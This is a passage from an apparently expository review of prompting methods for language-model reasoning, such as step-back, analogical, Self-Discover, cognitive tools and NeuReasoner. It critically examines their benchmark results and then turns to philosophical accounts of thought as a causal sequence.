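*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) had the model state the relevant principles in one call and use them to solve the problem in another, because a problem can be easy once the solver has the right principle. For example, suppose the temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The ideal gas law is $PV = nRT$, where $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ a constant, so the pressure falls to $2/8$, or a quarter, of its original value. For questions of fact, the model replaced the question with a broader one, such as asking about Estella Leopold's education history instead of which school she attended between August and November 1954.

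On high-school physics questions, PaLM 2 scored 66.4% unaided, 65.0% with step-by-step prompting and 73.2% with the step-back prompt. In chemistry, the figures were 70.9%, 75.3% and 81.8%. With GPT-4, the step-back prompt beat step-by-step prompting by only 1.6 points in physics (151 questions) and 0.3 in chemistry (203 questions). Perhaps the stronger model already recalled the right principle whenever it wrote out its steps. If so, a prompt for abstraction becomes unnecessary as models improve, at least on questions at this level.

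Step-back prompting didn't help on GSM8K either, where PaLM 2 scored 84.3% with it and 84.4% with step-by-step prompting. Zheng and colleagues suggest that principles such as addition and subtraction are too simple to need retrieving. This is also a reason not to expect much from the abstraction step in cognitive prompting, whose main results come from the same dataset.

Abstraction helped more with questions about dated facts. On the harder half of the TimeQA dataset, PaLM 2 scored 40.4% from memory, 46.8% with a search for relevant passages, and 62.3% when the search also used the broader question. Zheng and colleagues suppose that facts about a person's whole education are easier to find than a fact about four months of it. Abstraction therefore seems to have improved the search at least as much as the reasoning.

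In physics, more than 90% of the method's remaining errors came after the model had named the principle, mostly in reasoning or calculation. One worked example was enough to teach the model to name the principle, but applying it was still hard.

### Recalling similar problems

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns another of Polya's questions, "Do I know a related problem?", into a prompt. In a single answer, the model recalls three to five problems that resemble the new one, explains the solution of each and then solves the new one. In one example, an airline hands out three steak and three fish meals at random to a crew of six, and the model has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container, and then correctly calculated $\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{5}=\tfrac{1}{5}$.

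On MATH, a collection of competition problems from different branches of mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% with this method, 33.9% with step-by-step prompting and 34.9% with five fixed worked examples. On GSM8K the figures were 77.8%, 75.8% and 76.7%. Weak models did not benefit in the same way because they couldn't produce useful examples. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 correct answers and found that the recalled problems were irrelevant or wrongly solved in 15 of them, so the model apparently didn't always need a good example to answer correctly.

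Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether relevance matters by changing a few words of the prompt so that GPT-3.5 recalled irrelevant problems instead of relevant ones. On GSM8K, it scored 71.5% after recalling relevant problems and 75.3% after recalling biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. Irrelevant examples of every type also did better on MATH. A similarity measure confirmed that the relevant examples were much closer to the problem, so the model had not ignored the instruction. On five logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, relevant examples had the best average, but by only 1.3 points.

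Despite the photosynthesis result, analogy can help when the solutions to the examples are mostly right. A problem similar to a hard one tends to be hard as well, and the model often got it wrong. In a sample from MATH, 62% of the relevant examples had correct solutions, against 86% of randomly chosen maths problems. Qin and colleagues then took the examples out of the model's answers, replaced their solutions with better ones from GPT-4, and put them into a new prompt. GPT-3.5 then scored 44.4% on MATH with relevant examples and 40.0% with random ones. On GSM8K, relevance still made no difference.

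Some of that improvement may come from the help of a stronger model. Correctness can't explain all of the improvement, because using random numbers as the answers lowered the MATH scores by less than two points. Qin and colleagues did not test a condition with no examples, so their experiment does not show whether recalling photosynthesis is better than recalling nothing.

### Second thoughts

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and metacognitive prompts have a model monitor its own judgment. In Wang and Zhao's (2023) method, the model first interprets a text and makes a preliminary judgment. It then re-examines that judgment, gives a final decision with reasons, and rates its confidence. Wang and Zhao meant the method to improve language understanding more than calculation. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes the connection between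 such methods and full metacognitive reasoning as still in its early stages.

The difficulty is that the same model makes the judgment and reviews it. Deng and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning, and that self-correction did no better than self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Tests of a prompt that asks a model to review its judgment should therefore compare it with self-consistency using the same amount of compute.

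### Letting the model choose

All these methods fix the operation in advance, whether or not the task calls for it. *Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) gives the model about 40 short descriptions of ways to reason, such as "critical thinking" or breaking a problem into sub-problems, and lets it assemble its own procedure in three steps. The model first selects the descriptions that look useful for a few sample problems, without seeing the answers. It then adapts them to the task, so the advice about sub-problems might become an instruction to do each arithmetic operation in order. Finally, it turns the adapted descriptions into a form with named fields, guided by a form that a person wrote for a different task. The model usually does this once per task and then fills in the same form for every problem.

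In Kramer and Baumann's self-adaptive variant, by contrast, the model picks each operation while it is already solving the problem.

One test problem gives the coordinates of a path and asks what shape it draws. With step-by-step prompting and with plan-and-solve, the model made a wrong assertion early on and never corrected it. When it followed its own form, it compared the first and last coordinates, found they matched and concluded that the path was closed, which led to the right answer, a heptagon.

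GPT-4's scores varied a great deal between tasks:

| GPT-4 with | BIG-Bench Hard | Thinking for Doing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 58% | 51% | 70.5% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| Plan-and-solve | 73% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-Discover | 81% | 85% | 73% |

The gain on MATH is four problems out of 200. It is very large on Thinking for Doing, where the model has to work out what characters know in order to choose an action. All the problems in that set are of one kind, so a single good procedure can fix most of them. Least-to-most prompting had a similar effect on SCAN, but on Thinking for Doing the model composed the procedure itself.

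The table also contains an early retest of plan-and-solve. The prompt had beaten step-by-step prompting on all six arithmetic datasets with a GPT-3 model, but with GPT-4 it scored slightly lower on both BIG-Bench Hard and MATH.

The combination seems to have helped, not just the variety of advice. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers ran GPT-4 once with each of the 40 descriptions and took the most common answer. This needed 40 calls per problem and did worse than the single form. The combined method had much the same limits as abstraction. In an analysis of PaLM 2 on MATH, 87.5% of the procedures were good enough for a human expert to follow to the right answer, and about three quarters of the failures came from errors in calculation.

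### Asking for System 2 by name

Some prompts refer to the two systems directly instead of specifying operations. In *Prompting Techniques for Reducing Social Bias in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) tested such prompts on questions that invite stereotypes, across nine categories of social bias. They compared System 1 and System 2 prompts with step-by-step prompting and with a plain instruction to avoid bias. They also varied whether the model answered with a human or a machine persona. If a System 2 prompt works by getting the model to imitate a careful person, a human persona should matter.

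A human persona tended to reduce bias, but so did the System 2 prompts, step-by-step prompting and the plain instruction, and the best combination depended on the model and the category. The results therefore don't show that a persona is generally necessary. The largest drop in stereotypical judgments was 19% in the 2024 version of the paper and 33% in the 2025 version. Both figures come from the best of many combinations, so a typical drop would be smaller.

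Fewer stereotypes are weak evidence of slower thinking, since a plain instruction to avoid them and rephrasing the question also reduce them. In Deng and colleagues' test on StereoSet, GPT-4 avoided both the stereotype and its opposite in 7% of cases with the bare question, 35% with step-by-step prompting and 42% with rephrasing. The rephrasing prompt didn't mention System 2 or bias.

### Which operations had work to do

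Researchers have run few such tests on newer models. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes least-to-most prompting among its baselines for questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. On VSI-Bench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.6 when it answered directly, 53.7 with a chain of thought and 59.5 with least-to-most prompting. It scored about as well with a prompt for exploring several lines of reasoning (58.9) and one for drawing up a rough map of the room (59.7). Since three such different operations produced nearly the same gain, it probably comes from something they share, such as examining the scene for longer. On a second benchmark, direct answers, chain of thought and least-to-most prompting scored within a tenth of a point of each other. A smaller model, MiMo-VL-7B, did slightly worse on VSI-Bench with least-to-most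 prompting than with direct answers.

This doesn't overturn the result on SCAN, because the video questions weren't built to be longer than the examples in the prompt. But both this result and the older studies suggest that the benefit of an operation depends on the task. The table lists gains in percentage points over step-by-step reasoning, except for TimeQA, where the gain is over search alone. The models differ from row to row.

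| Prompt | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on a task that suits the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | 1.5 | 83.5 (long SCAN commands) |
| System 2 Attention | – | 9.6 (arithmetic with an on-topic distraction) |
| Step-back | −0.1 | 15.5 (harder half of TimeQA) |
| Analogical | 2.0 | 3.4 (MATH) |
| Plan-and-solve | 1.8 | – |

No gain on GSM8K in the table is above two points, but gains vary with the model and the prompt's wording. The longer plan-and-solve prompt gained 2.9 points. Analogical prompting gained 3.5 points with PaLM 2 and 10.7 with text-davinci-003, which was also given a demonstration of how to recall problems. Kramer and Baumann's eight operations together gained two to four points on GSM8K without solved examples. That is within the range of these single operations, but the models were newer and had less room to improve.

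Decomposition has the strongest evidence of being necessary for some tasks. Its advantage grew with the length of the problem, and the control prompt on SCAN differed only in leaving decomposition out. Filtering has the next strongest evidence, because putting the removed text back undid part of the gain. Abstraction clearly helped with dated facts, but in physics its advantage over step-by-step prompting nearly disappeared with a stronger model. The evidence for analogy and planning is little more than a higher average score, and irrelevant examples raised the average even more than analogous ones. Rephrasing raised the average mostly when compared with a baseline without steps, although it did keep GPT-4 from choosing irrelevant continuations on StereoSet.

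In the two clearest cases, the researchers also knew beforehand what the problems demanded. They had chosen problems with commands that were too long or with irrelevant sentences, and wrote a prompt to match. Of these methods, only Self-Discover required the model to work out which operations a task needed, and even then the model usually chose them once for a whole set of similar problems.

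## Operations run as separate calls to the model

A model can also choose operations while it works on a problem and run each one as a fresh call with its own prompt. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Brown Ebouky, Andrea Bartezzaghi and Mattia Rigotti call such an operation a cognitive tool. A cognitive tool is the same model called with a different instruction and less context, whereas a language model's tools are usually outside programs, such as search engines or calculators.

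### Why separation might help

A model that follows Kramer and Baumann's arithmetic prompt verifies its solution in the last of the eight steps. By then its input contains all eight instructions, its restatement of the problem and its whole calculation, including any mistakes, and all of this influences the next token. A separate call that only checks the solution starts with one instruction, the problem and the solution. Ebouky and colleagues argue that the steps interfere with each other and that separate calls reduce the interference. System 2 Attention gave this argument some support, since its advantage shrank when Weston and Sukhbaatar put the distracting text back next to the filtered version.

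The drawback is that a call can't use information it doesn't receive. In the rolls problem, if one call works out that the school is 42 rolls short and passes on only that number, the next call can't work out how many bags to buy, because its input doesn't include the size of a bag. Separation therefore helps only if removing the interference improves the answer more than losing the information harms it.

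### Four tools and a loop

| Tool | What the call receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Understand question | The problem | The concepts and variables involved, useful theorems and a plan |
| Recall related | The problem | Two or three similar problems with full solutions |
| Examine answer | The problem and the reasoning so far | A verdict on the solution, with any errors and suggested fixes |
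| Backtracking | The problem and the reasoning so far | The first faulty step, the last sound one and a new strategy |

The prompts for the first three operations instruct the model not to give the answer to the problem in those calls. "Recall related" is essentially analogical prompting run as a separate call.

The main model reads the problem and writes a line that names a tool and supplies its input. A program runs the call and adds the result to the main model's text. The model then calls another tool or gives its answer. It can call the tools in any order and may skip some. The operations are only partly separated. Each tool receives little text, but the main model's input grows with each result, and a tool that examines an answer also receives the argument for it, which may be persuasive and wrong.

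A fifth tool writes Python code for a computer to run. It produced the answer in the example that Ebouky and colleagues print in full, the greatest common divisor problem that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong without tools. With tools, the model first called "understand question", which recommended splitting each number into prime factors. The model didn't follow this plan. It called the code tool, whose program used Python's built-in function for greatest common divisors and printed the correct answer, 21. Finally, "examine answer" wrote four test cases and reported that all of them passed, although the printed record shows no program running them.

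### The test against cognitive prompting

Ebouky and colleagues compared their tools with the arithmetic version of Kramer and Baumann's prompt on about 50 maths problems. The baseline was the question with the words "Solve the math problem" in front of it. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Baseline | Cognitive prompting | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
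| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

Cognitive prompting scored 1.8 points lower than the baseline on both small models, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it reliably matched or outperformed the baseline. It scored 2.4 points higher on the larger Qwen. One problem in 50 is worth two points, so all three differences are best read as ties. Only Llama 70B clearly benefited from the eight steps.

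All four models scored higher with the tools than with the eight-step prompt, by 6 to 14 points, or three to seven problems out of 50. A score of 80% on 50 problems has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and rerunning the same problems doesn't reduce the error that comes from having so few. The improvement across all four models is better evidence than any single model's result, though the results aren't fully independent because every model was tested on the same problems.

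It is much less clear that the improvement came from running the operations separately. The models with tools could execute code, made several calls instead of one, chose their own order and used a different set of operations. The comparison was also with the fixed-order version of cognitive prompting, which on Kramer's figures performed worse than the self-chosen order on the two Llama models he tested. Isolating the effect of separation would require putting the same four instructions into a single prompt, with the same access to Python, and measuring any drop in accuracy.

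The baseline scores may also be too low. Llama 70B scored 20 points higher than the 8B model with tools but only 4 points higher without them, a strangely small gap between models of such different sizes. The printed baseline prompt contains no instruction on how to present the final answer, while the eight-step prompt specifies a format. If the scoring program missed some correct answers, any prompt that made answers easier to find would have raised the score, as Kojima and colleagues' two answer phrases did on StrategyQA.

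On larger problem sets, Ebouky and colleagues compared the tools only with the baseline. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from MATH, the gains were 2.0 points for Qwen 7B, 7.7 for Qwen 32B, 7.5 for Llama 8B and 17.7 for Llama 70B. With 500 problems, small sample size can't explain the larger gains. The bigger model gained more in both families, whereas Kramer and Baumann found proportionally larger gains for smaller models. Perhaps a model must already be fairly capable to call the right tool or write a working program.

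### Thirty problems and GPT-4.1

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard problems from an American competition for high-school students. In the first version of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 8 of them (26.7%) without tools and 13 (43.3%) with tools. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 44.6%. The tools had apparently brought an ordinary model almost level with one trained to reason, which bears on the debate over what reinforcement learning adds.

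A gain of five problems could be due to chance. In the most favourable case, the model solved five new problems with tools and still solved the original eight. If tools made no difference, each of those five changes would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way in about one of every 16 experiments. The version published at NeurIPS revised the scores to 32% and 53%, which moved GPT-4.1 with tools ahead of o1-preview.

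The baseline varies even more than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 48.1% for plain GPT-4.1 on the same 30 problems. This is higher than the score with tools in the first version of the paper, and only 5 points below the score with tools in the second. OpenAI may have used a different prompt or different settings, in which case that change raised the score about as much as the tools did.

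Python also makes the comparison with o1-preview harder to interpret. When OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and o4-mini, it said that access to a computer makes AIME meaningfully easier and that scores obtained with it should not be compared with those obtained without it. AIME answers are whole numbers, and a short program can find some of them by trying every possibility.

### NeuReasoner

*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system of separate calls, tested on tasks from psychology as well as on mathematics and code. At each step, a model acting as the "orchestrator" picks two prompts, called lenses, and the same model runs each in a separate call.

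One lens comes from a list of six based on the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "about questions"), which Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas proposed in 2013. According to this theory, people reason to settle a question. They keep several possible answers in mind and discard some as information arrives, which usually works well but sometimes eliminates the right answer too early. The six lenses are for stating the question, exposing its assumptions, dividing it into smaller questions, proposing an answer, checking whether the answer settles the question, and reopening the inquiry if it doesn't.

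The other lens is one of four named after networks in the human brain. Each directs the model's attention to a different area: language, logic and control, other people's beliefs and intentions, or imagining how a situation might unfold. The logic lens, for example, prompts the model to list constraints, competing options and intermediate values. Javadov and colleagues don't claim that these prompts simulate the brain networks.

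If $\pi$ is the model, $\mathcal N$ the four brain lenses, $\mathcal C$ the six question lenses and $h_t$ everything the orchestrator has collected by step $t$, its decision is

$$s_t=\pi_{\text{orch}}(h_t)\in(\mathcal N\times\mathcal C)\cup\{\text{commit}(a)\}$$

It either picks one of the 24 possible pairs or commits to a final answer $a$. When it picks a pair $(n_t, c_t)$, each lens $\ell$ in the pair gets its own call, which produces the output

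$$o_t(\ell)=\pi_{\ell}(q,d_t,r_t)$$

Here $q$ is the original question, $d_t$ is a short instruction from the orchestrator, and $r_t$ is the output of one earlier step, which the orchestrator can include or omit. Neither call receives the other's output or the rest of the conversation. Both outputs are added to $h_{t+1}$, and the loop continues until the orchestrator commits or runs out of steps. Because every call includes $q$, it always has the facts in the question, such as the size of a bag of rolls, but it can lack an intermediate result that the orchestrator leaves out.

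In one example, a wheel of fortune gives the chances that each of two urns was chosen, a ball drawn from the chosen urn is blue, and the model has to estimate the probability of an urn. By Bayes' rule, the probability of urn A after the draw is

$$P(A\mid \text{blue})=\frac{P(A)\,P(\text{blue}\mid A)}{P(A)\,P(\text{blue}\mid A)+P(B)\,P(\text{blue}\mid B)}$$

When blue balls are equally common in both urns, the two likelihoods cancel and the draw doesn't change the probability, although the example appears to require an update. After two steps, Qwen3 14B determined that no update was needed and kept the probability from the wheel.

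### Seven tasks from psychology

The urns belong to a set of seven psychology experiments that Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, converted into text for language models. Several of them use "bandits", choices between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each result is on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the average person scores 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{x-x_{\text{random}}}{x_{\text{human}}-x_{\text{random}}}$$

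A score can be negative or well above 1. If people do only slightly better than chance on a task, the denominator is small, so a modest difference in reward becomes a large difference in score.

Javadov and colleagues used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer directly or, in the thinking mode its developers trained, write a long chain of thought first. They compared thinking mode with NeuReasoner running on the same model with thinking switched off. Each cell lists thinking mode's score first, then NeuReasoner's.

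| Task | What the model does | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which urn a ball came from | 1.60 / 1.57 | 1.60 / 1.60 | 1.60 / 1.60 |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and more money later | 0.75 / 2.42 | 2.42 / 2.42 | −1.76 / 2.42 |
| Horizon task | Sees four payouts from two machines, then plays one or six more times | 2.48 / 4.37 | 1.84 / 1.72 | −0.36 / 3.26 |
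| Instrumental learning | Learns which symbol in each of four pairs pays better | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 1.48 | 0.71 / 1.88 |
| Restless bandit | Plays two machines that swap payouts every few rounds, and rates its confidence | 0.61 / 0.85 | 1.36 / 0.91 | 1.18 / 0.86 |
| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon for money that is lost if it bursts | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.06 |
| Two-step task | Chooses a place, then an option there that may hold treasure | 0.67 / 0.44 | 1.19 / 1.00 | 1.26 / 2.67 |

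Averaged over all tasks and model sizes, NeuReasoner scored 1.55, the thinking mode 0.92 and the plain model 0.26. Two tasks account for most of NeuReasoner's lead. One is temporal discounting, which measures patience rather than accuracy, so a score of 2.42 indicates a preference unlike that of most people. The other is the horizon task, whose scale is so inflated, as just described, that Javadov and colleagues left it out of a later comparison. Without these two tasks, the thinking mode and NeuReasoner average 0.79 and 0.77 at 8B, 1.03 and 1.02 at 14B, and 0.98 and 1.41 at 32B. NeuReasoner then leads only with the largest model, because of its scores on instrumental learning and the two-step task.

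Even these differences rest on little data. The two-step result comes from one session of about 25 rounds, the horizon result from one session of about 100 rounds, and the temporal discounting result from a single run. Javadov and colleagues list a standard error of zero for these tasks, but only because each has a single result, so its variation can't be estimated. Instrumental learning had eight runs, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.5, which are too large to distinguish the two methods at 8B or 14B. At 32B the gap is about two and a half standard errors.

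The evidence for NeuReasoner's failures is stronger than the evidence for most of its successes. On the restless bandit, the thinking mode beat NeuReasoner by more than three standard errors at both 14B and 32B. It was also ahead on the balloon task at 32B, though both methods did badly on that task, with no score above 0.27. At 8B, NeuReasoner was level on the balloon task and slightly ahead on the bandit, within the margin of error. Javadov and colleagues conclude that risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty are hard to recover with prompts.

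A model can also earn a high reward without using the strategy a task was meant to measure. In the horizon task, people deliberately try the machine they know less about, which is called directed exploration. In 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models earned more than people on this task with almost no directed exploration. With Qwen3 32B, NeuReasoner earned far more than the thinking mode but scored −0.61 for directed exploration, compared with 3.18 for the thinking mode.

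For the maths and programming tests, Javadov and colleagues gave NeuReasoner a Python interpreter. With the 32B model, it matched or beat the thinking mode on three sets of maths problems (for example, 69% against 63% on AIME) and scored 1.3 points lower on programming. It did well partly because the baseline was weak, since the 32B model's thinking mode scored 11 points lower on AIME than the 8B model's. With the 8B model, NeuReasoner scored 29% on AIME, against 74% for the thinking mode. On AMC, an easier competition, it solved about 50% of the problems, while the same model solved 60% without thinking or Python. These results may mean that small models are poor at orchestrating the calls.

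### Structure or more computation

NeuReasoner made 11 to 39 calls for each decision on the psychology tasks, depending on the task and the size of the model. Each step takes three calls, one by the orchestrator and two by the lenses, so a decision took roughly 3 to 13 steps. Any method might improve with that many extra calls, so Javadov and colleagues gave two simpler methods the same number. One was self-consistency, applied to direct answers. The other was iterative refinement, which repeatedly prompted the model to reconsider its previous answer.

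| Task | Self-consistency, 8B | Refinement, 8B | NeuReasoner, 8B | Self-consistency, 32B | Refinement, 32B | NeuReasoner, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| Horizon task | 0.73 | −0.66 | 4.37 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 3.26 |
| Restless bandit | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Two-step task | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.96 | −2.16 | 2.67 |
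| Instrumental learning | −0.27 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 1.88 |
| Balloon task | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

At 8B, both simpler methods beat NeuReasoner on the two-step task, and refinement beat it on instrumental learning. At 32B, NeuReasoner did better in all three comparisons. Javadov and colleagues write that the simpler methods fell to the level of random choice or below, but self-consistency scored 0.96 on the two-step task, almost as high as the average person. The balloon scores come from a single episode, and at 32B even the plain model scored 0.05, so they can't be used to compare the methods.

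They conclude that equal computation doesn't replace structure, but the number of calls is a poor measure of computation. In these tasks the plain model answers with a machine's letter or a number, which takes one or two tokens. A vote among 39 such answers takes fewer than 80 tokens, while NeuReasoner wrote 3,900 tokens per decision at 8B and 9,000 at 32B. The votes were cast without any reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the lenses from that of written reasoning in general. The extra calls also often lowered scores. At 32B, refinement scored below a single direct answer on all six tasks, and self-consistency did so on five.

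The thinking mode is closer to NeuReasoner in output length, at 5,600 to 6,000 tokens per decision. At 14B, the two methods produced almost the same number of tokens, and the thinking mode averaged slightly higher over all seven tasks (1.34 against 1.32). This comparison is flawed too, because the thinking mode also benefits from training. NeuReasoner cost 6.7 times as much at that size, largely because the model has to reread the instructions and the question on every call.

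If the structure explained the gains, removing parts of it should lower the scores. Javadov and colleagues removed one lens at a time and measured the change on four tasks. Without the lens that exposes assumptions, the average fell by 0.30 at 8B and 0.15 at 32B, and it fell by similar amounts without the lens that proposes an answer. But at each size, half of the removals raised the average. The largest increase, 0.20, came from removing the logic lens at 32B, although the model had used that lens in at least 85% of its steps on every task. On probabilistic reasoning at 32B, no removal changed the score by more than 0.002. The choice of lenses hardly seems to matter on that task, as long as the model works the problem out in writing. Coda-Forno and colleagues had already found that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting improves probabilistic reasoning.

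*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, though with different systems, because the methods it tests use similar amounts of computation. A chain of thought scored 64.3%. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, scored 68.7%. A debate between copies of a model scored 70.0%, and a "mixture of agents", in which later calls combine the answers of earlier ones, scored 71.4%. Sampling more chains of thought and voting therefore gained 4.4 points, and the best structured method gained another 2.7.

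*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches the opposite result on questions that require combining several facts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, one model working alone scored 55.1% and a chain of calls scored 50.7%. With only 100 tokens, the chain led 46.2% to 33.3%, but it also wrote nearly four times as many visible words as the single model, so it may have done much of its thinking outside the budget.

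A single longer answer can also score higher than a debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model was told to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer. It scored 66.7% on a set of hard knowledge questions using 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The strongest method overall was isolated self-correction, in which copies of the model revise their answers without reading each other's. This fits the argument about interference, although the copies all did the same job instead of each specialising in one operation.

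## Reasoning as a causal sequence of thoughts

A prompt can get a model to write a series of steps, but a series of steps isn't always reasoning. Suppose someone working on the rolls problem thinks "42 rolls are missing", then "a bag holds 6", then "7 bags". If the first two thoughts led to the third, a shortage of 48 would have led to 8 bags. If the person was remembering last year's order, the answer would have been 7 either way. On one influential view, slow thinking is a series of mental events in which each causes the next because of its content, so the person was reasoning only in the first case. Philosophers developed this view long before language models existed, and AI researchers have since used it to explain why models that learn from human writing might not think the way people do.

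### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the view its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor held that people think in an inner language, Mentalese, with a vocabulary and grammar of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the best psychological theories of the day already relied on such a language, and that this was good reason to believe it exists.

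In this account, a thought is a brain event that instantiates a sentence of Mentalese, much as a mark on paper instantiates a letter. Someone who believes that whales are mammals is in a brain state that instantiates a sentence with that meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that thinking consists of causal chains of such brain events.

Fodor also proposed an explanation of how a physical organ could follow an argument. A computer can apply the rule "from *P* and *if P then Q*, derive *Q*" without access to what *P* and *Q* mean, because the rule depends only on the form of the sentences. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. A brain that worked this way would react only to the form of its inner sentences, but its thoughts would still follow logically from one another.

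A main objection is that this gives meaning no causal role. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi raised it at a workshop summarized in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022). Two species of frog could have nearly identical neural circuits, one of which detects flies and the other ants. Their similar signals would mean different things, yet surgeons might be able to swap the circuits without changing how either frog behaves. The meaning then seems like a label that an observer attaches afterwards. But when someone takes an umbrella because they believe it will rain, what they believe seems to be part of the cause. The philosopher Carrie Figdor notes that the overwhelming majority of writers on this problem either deny that such content can be a cause in Fodor's kind of model or find it very hard to see how it could be.

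Brian Cantwell Smith replied at the workshop with the example of a circuit that adds binary numbers. The electronics don't respond to numbers as such, but we can only make sense of the circuit as doing addition. The participants did not settle whether content really causes anything or only appears to.

The dispute matters less for language models than it might seem. One step "induces" the next, in the sense of dependence, if a change in what the first means would bring a matching change in the second, as in the case of the 48 missing rolls. Researchers can test this without settling the philosophy of meaning, for instance by editing a model's written steps.

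### A few variables at a time

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed a version of the idea for neural networks. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, separates everything the brain currently represents, $h_t$, from the content of a single conscious thought, $c_t$, which contains only a few elements that attention has picked out:

$$c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t)$$

The function $C$ selects each thought based on the current state, the previous thought $c_{t-1}$, and random noise $z_t$. Because of the noise, the same state can lead to different thoughts. Bengio describes reasoning as combining such thoughts in sequence to reach more complex predictions or actions.

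*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) describes System 2 reasoning as a sequence of thoughts that typically takes seconds and that people can usually put into words. System 1 still handles most of the processing, even in planning, where it supplies the candidates that System 2 evaluates.

Goyal and Bengio use global workspace theory to explain why thoughts come one after another. In this theory, specialised parts of the brain compete for a small shared store whose contents go out to all the others. Goyal and Bengio think this limited capacity suits the structure of our knowledge. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" relates very few things and makes a strong prediction, whereas it is very hard to find a rule that predicts one pixel of a photograph from three others. If useful knowledge about concepts comes in small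 pieces like the sentence about the ball, a mind can work out a lot by handling a few variables at a time and linking the pieces in short chains.

They also hypothesise that the things we can name are often causes and effects in the world, which a structural causal model can represent. Such a model has an equation for each variable:

$$X_i := f_i(\text{direct causes of } X_i,\; N_i)$$

where $N_i$ is noise. The equations describe what happens when someone intervenes. Altitude and average temperature go together, but moving a weather station uphill lowers the temperature it records, whereas heating the station doesn't move it downhill.

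Thoughts need not follow the order of causes in the world. Altitude affects temperature, but a hiker who notices the cold and concludes that the path must have climbed a long way reasons from effect to cause. The thought about temperature causes the thought about altitude. In a causal model of the hiker's reasoning, the arrow would therefore run from temperature to altitude, the reverse of its direction in a causal model of mountains.

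Neither paper offers evidence that people reason in this way. Both propose better learning systems, and Goyal and Bengio left open how to combine their ideas in one system. Both also describe the step from thought to sentence as lossy, meaning that the sentence contains less than the thought. This loss matters for models trained on text. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) adds that human thoughts are hidden intermediate quantities, whereas the symbols a language model generates are its output. A chain of thought that the user never sees is also intermediate, but it still consists of words.

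### Thoughts as hidden variables

A language model trained to predict writing could learn incorrectly how conclusions follow if the writing leaves out part of the thought behind it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to make this precise in *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models*, treating thoughts as the hidden variables of a structural causal model. Each value of a variable has a set of possible expressions. A writer chooses one expression for each thought and the order to write them in, and the language model receives only these expressions.

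Their main case has two premises and a conclusion, $C_1 \rightarrow A \leftarrow C_2$. Suppose $C_1$ is that someone heats a gas, $C_2$ is that the pressure stays constant, and $A$ is that the gas expands. A writer can put both premises first ("If you heat a gas at constant pressure, it expands") or put the conclusion in the middle ("If you heat a gas, it expands, provided the pressure stays constant"). To a human reader these are the same claim, but a model that learns by predicting the next token has to predict "expands" in the second sentence before it has read the condition about pressure.

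Imagine training texts about heated gases in which 80% concern a gas at constant pressure, which expands, and 20% a gas in a rigid sealed container, which can't. If every text follows the order $C_1, A, C_2$, the best available prediction after $C_1$ is an average over the premise that hasn't appeared yet:

$$\Pr(A\mid C_1)=\sum_{c_2}\Pr(c_2)\Pr(A\mid C_1,c_2)=0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0=0.8$$

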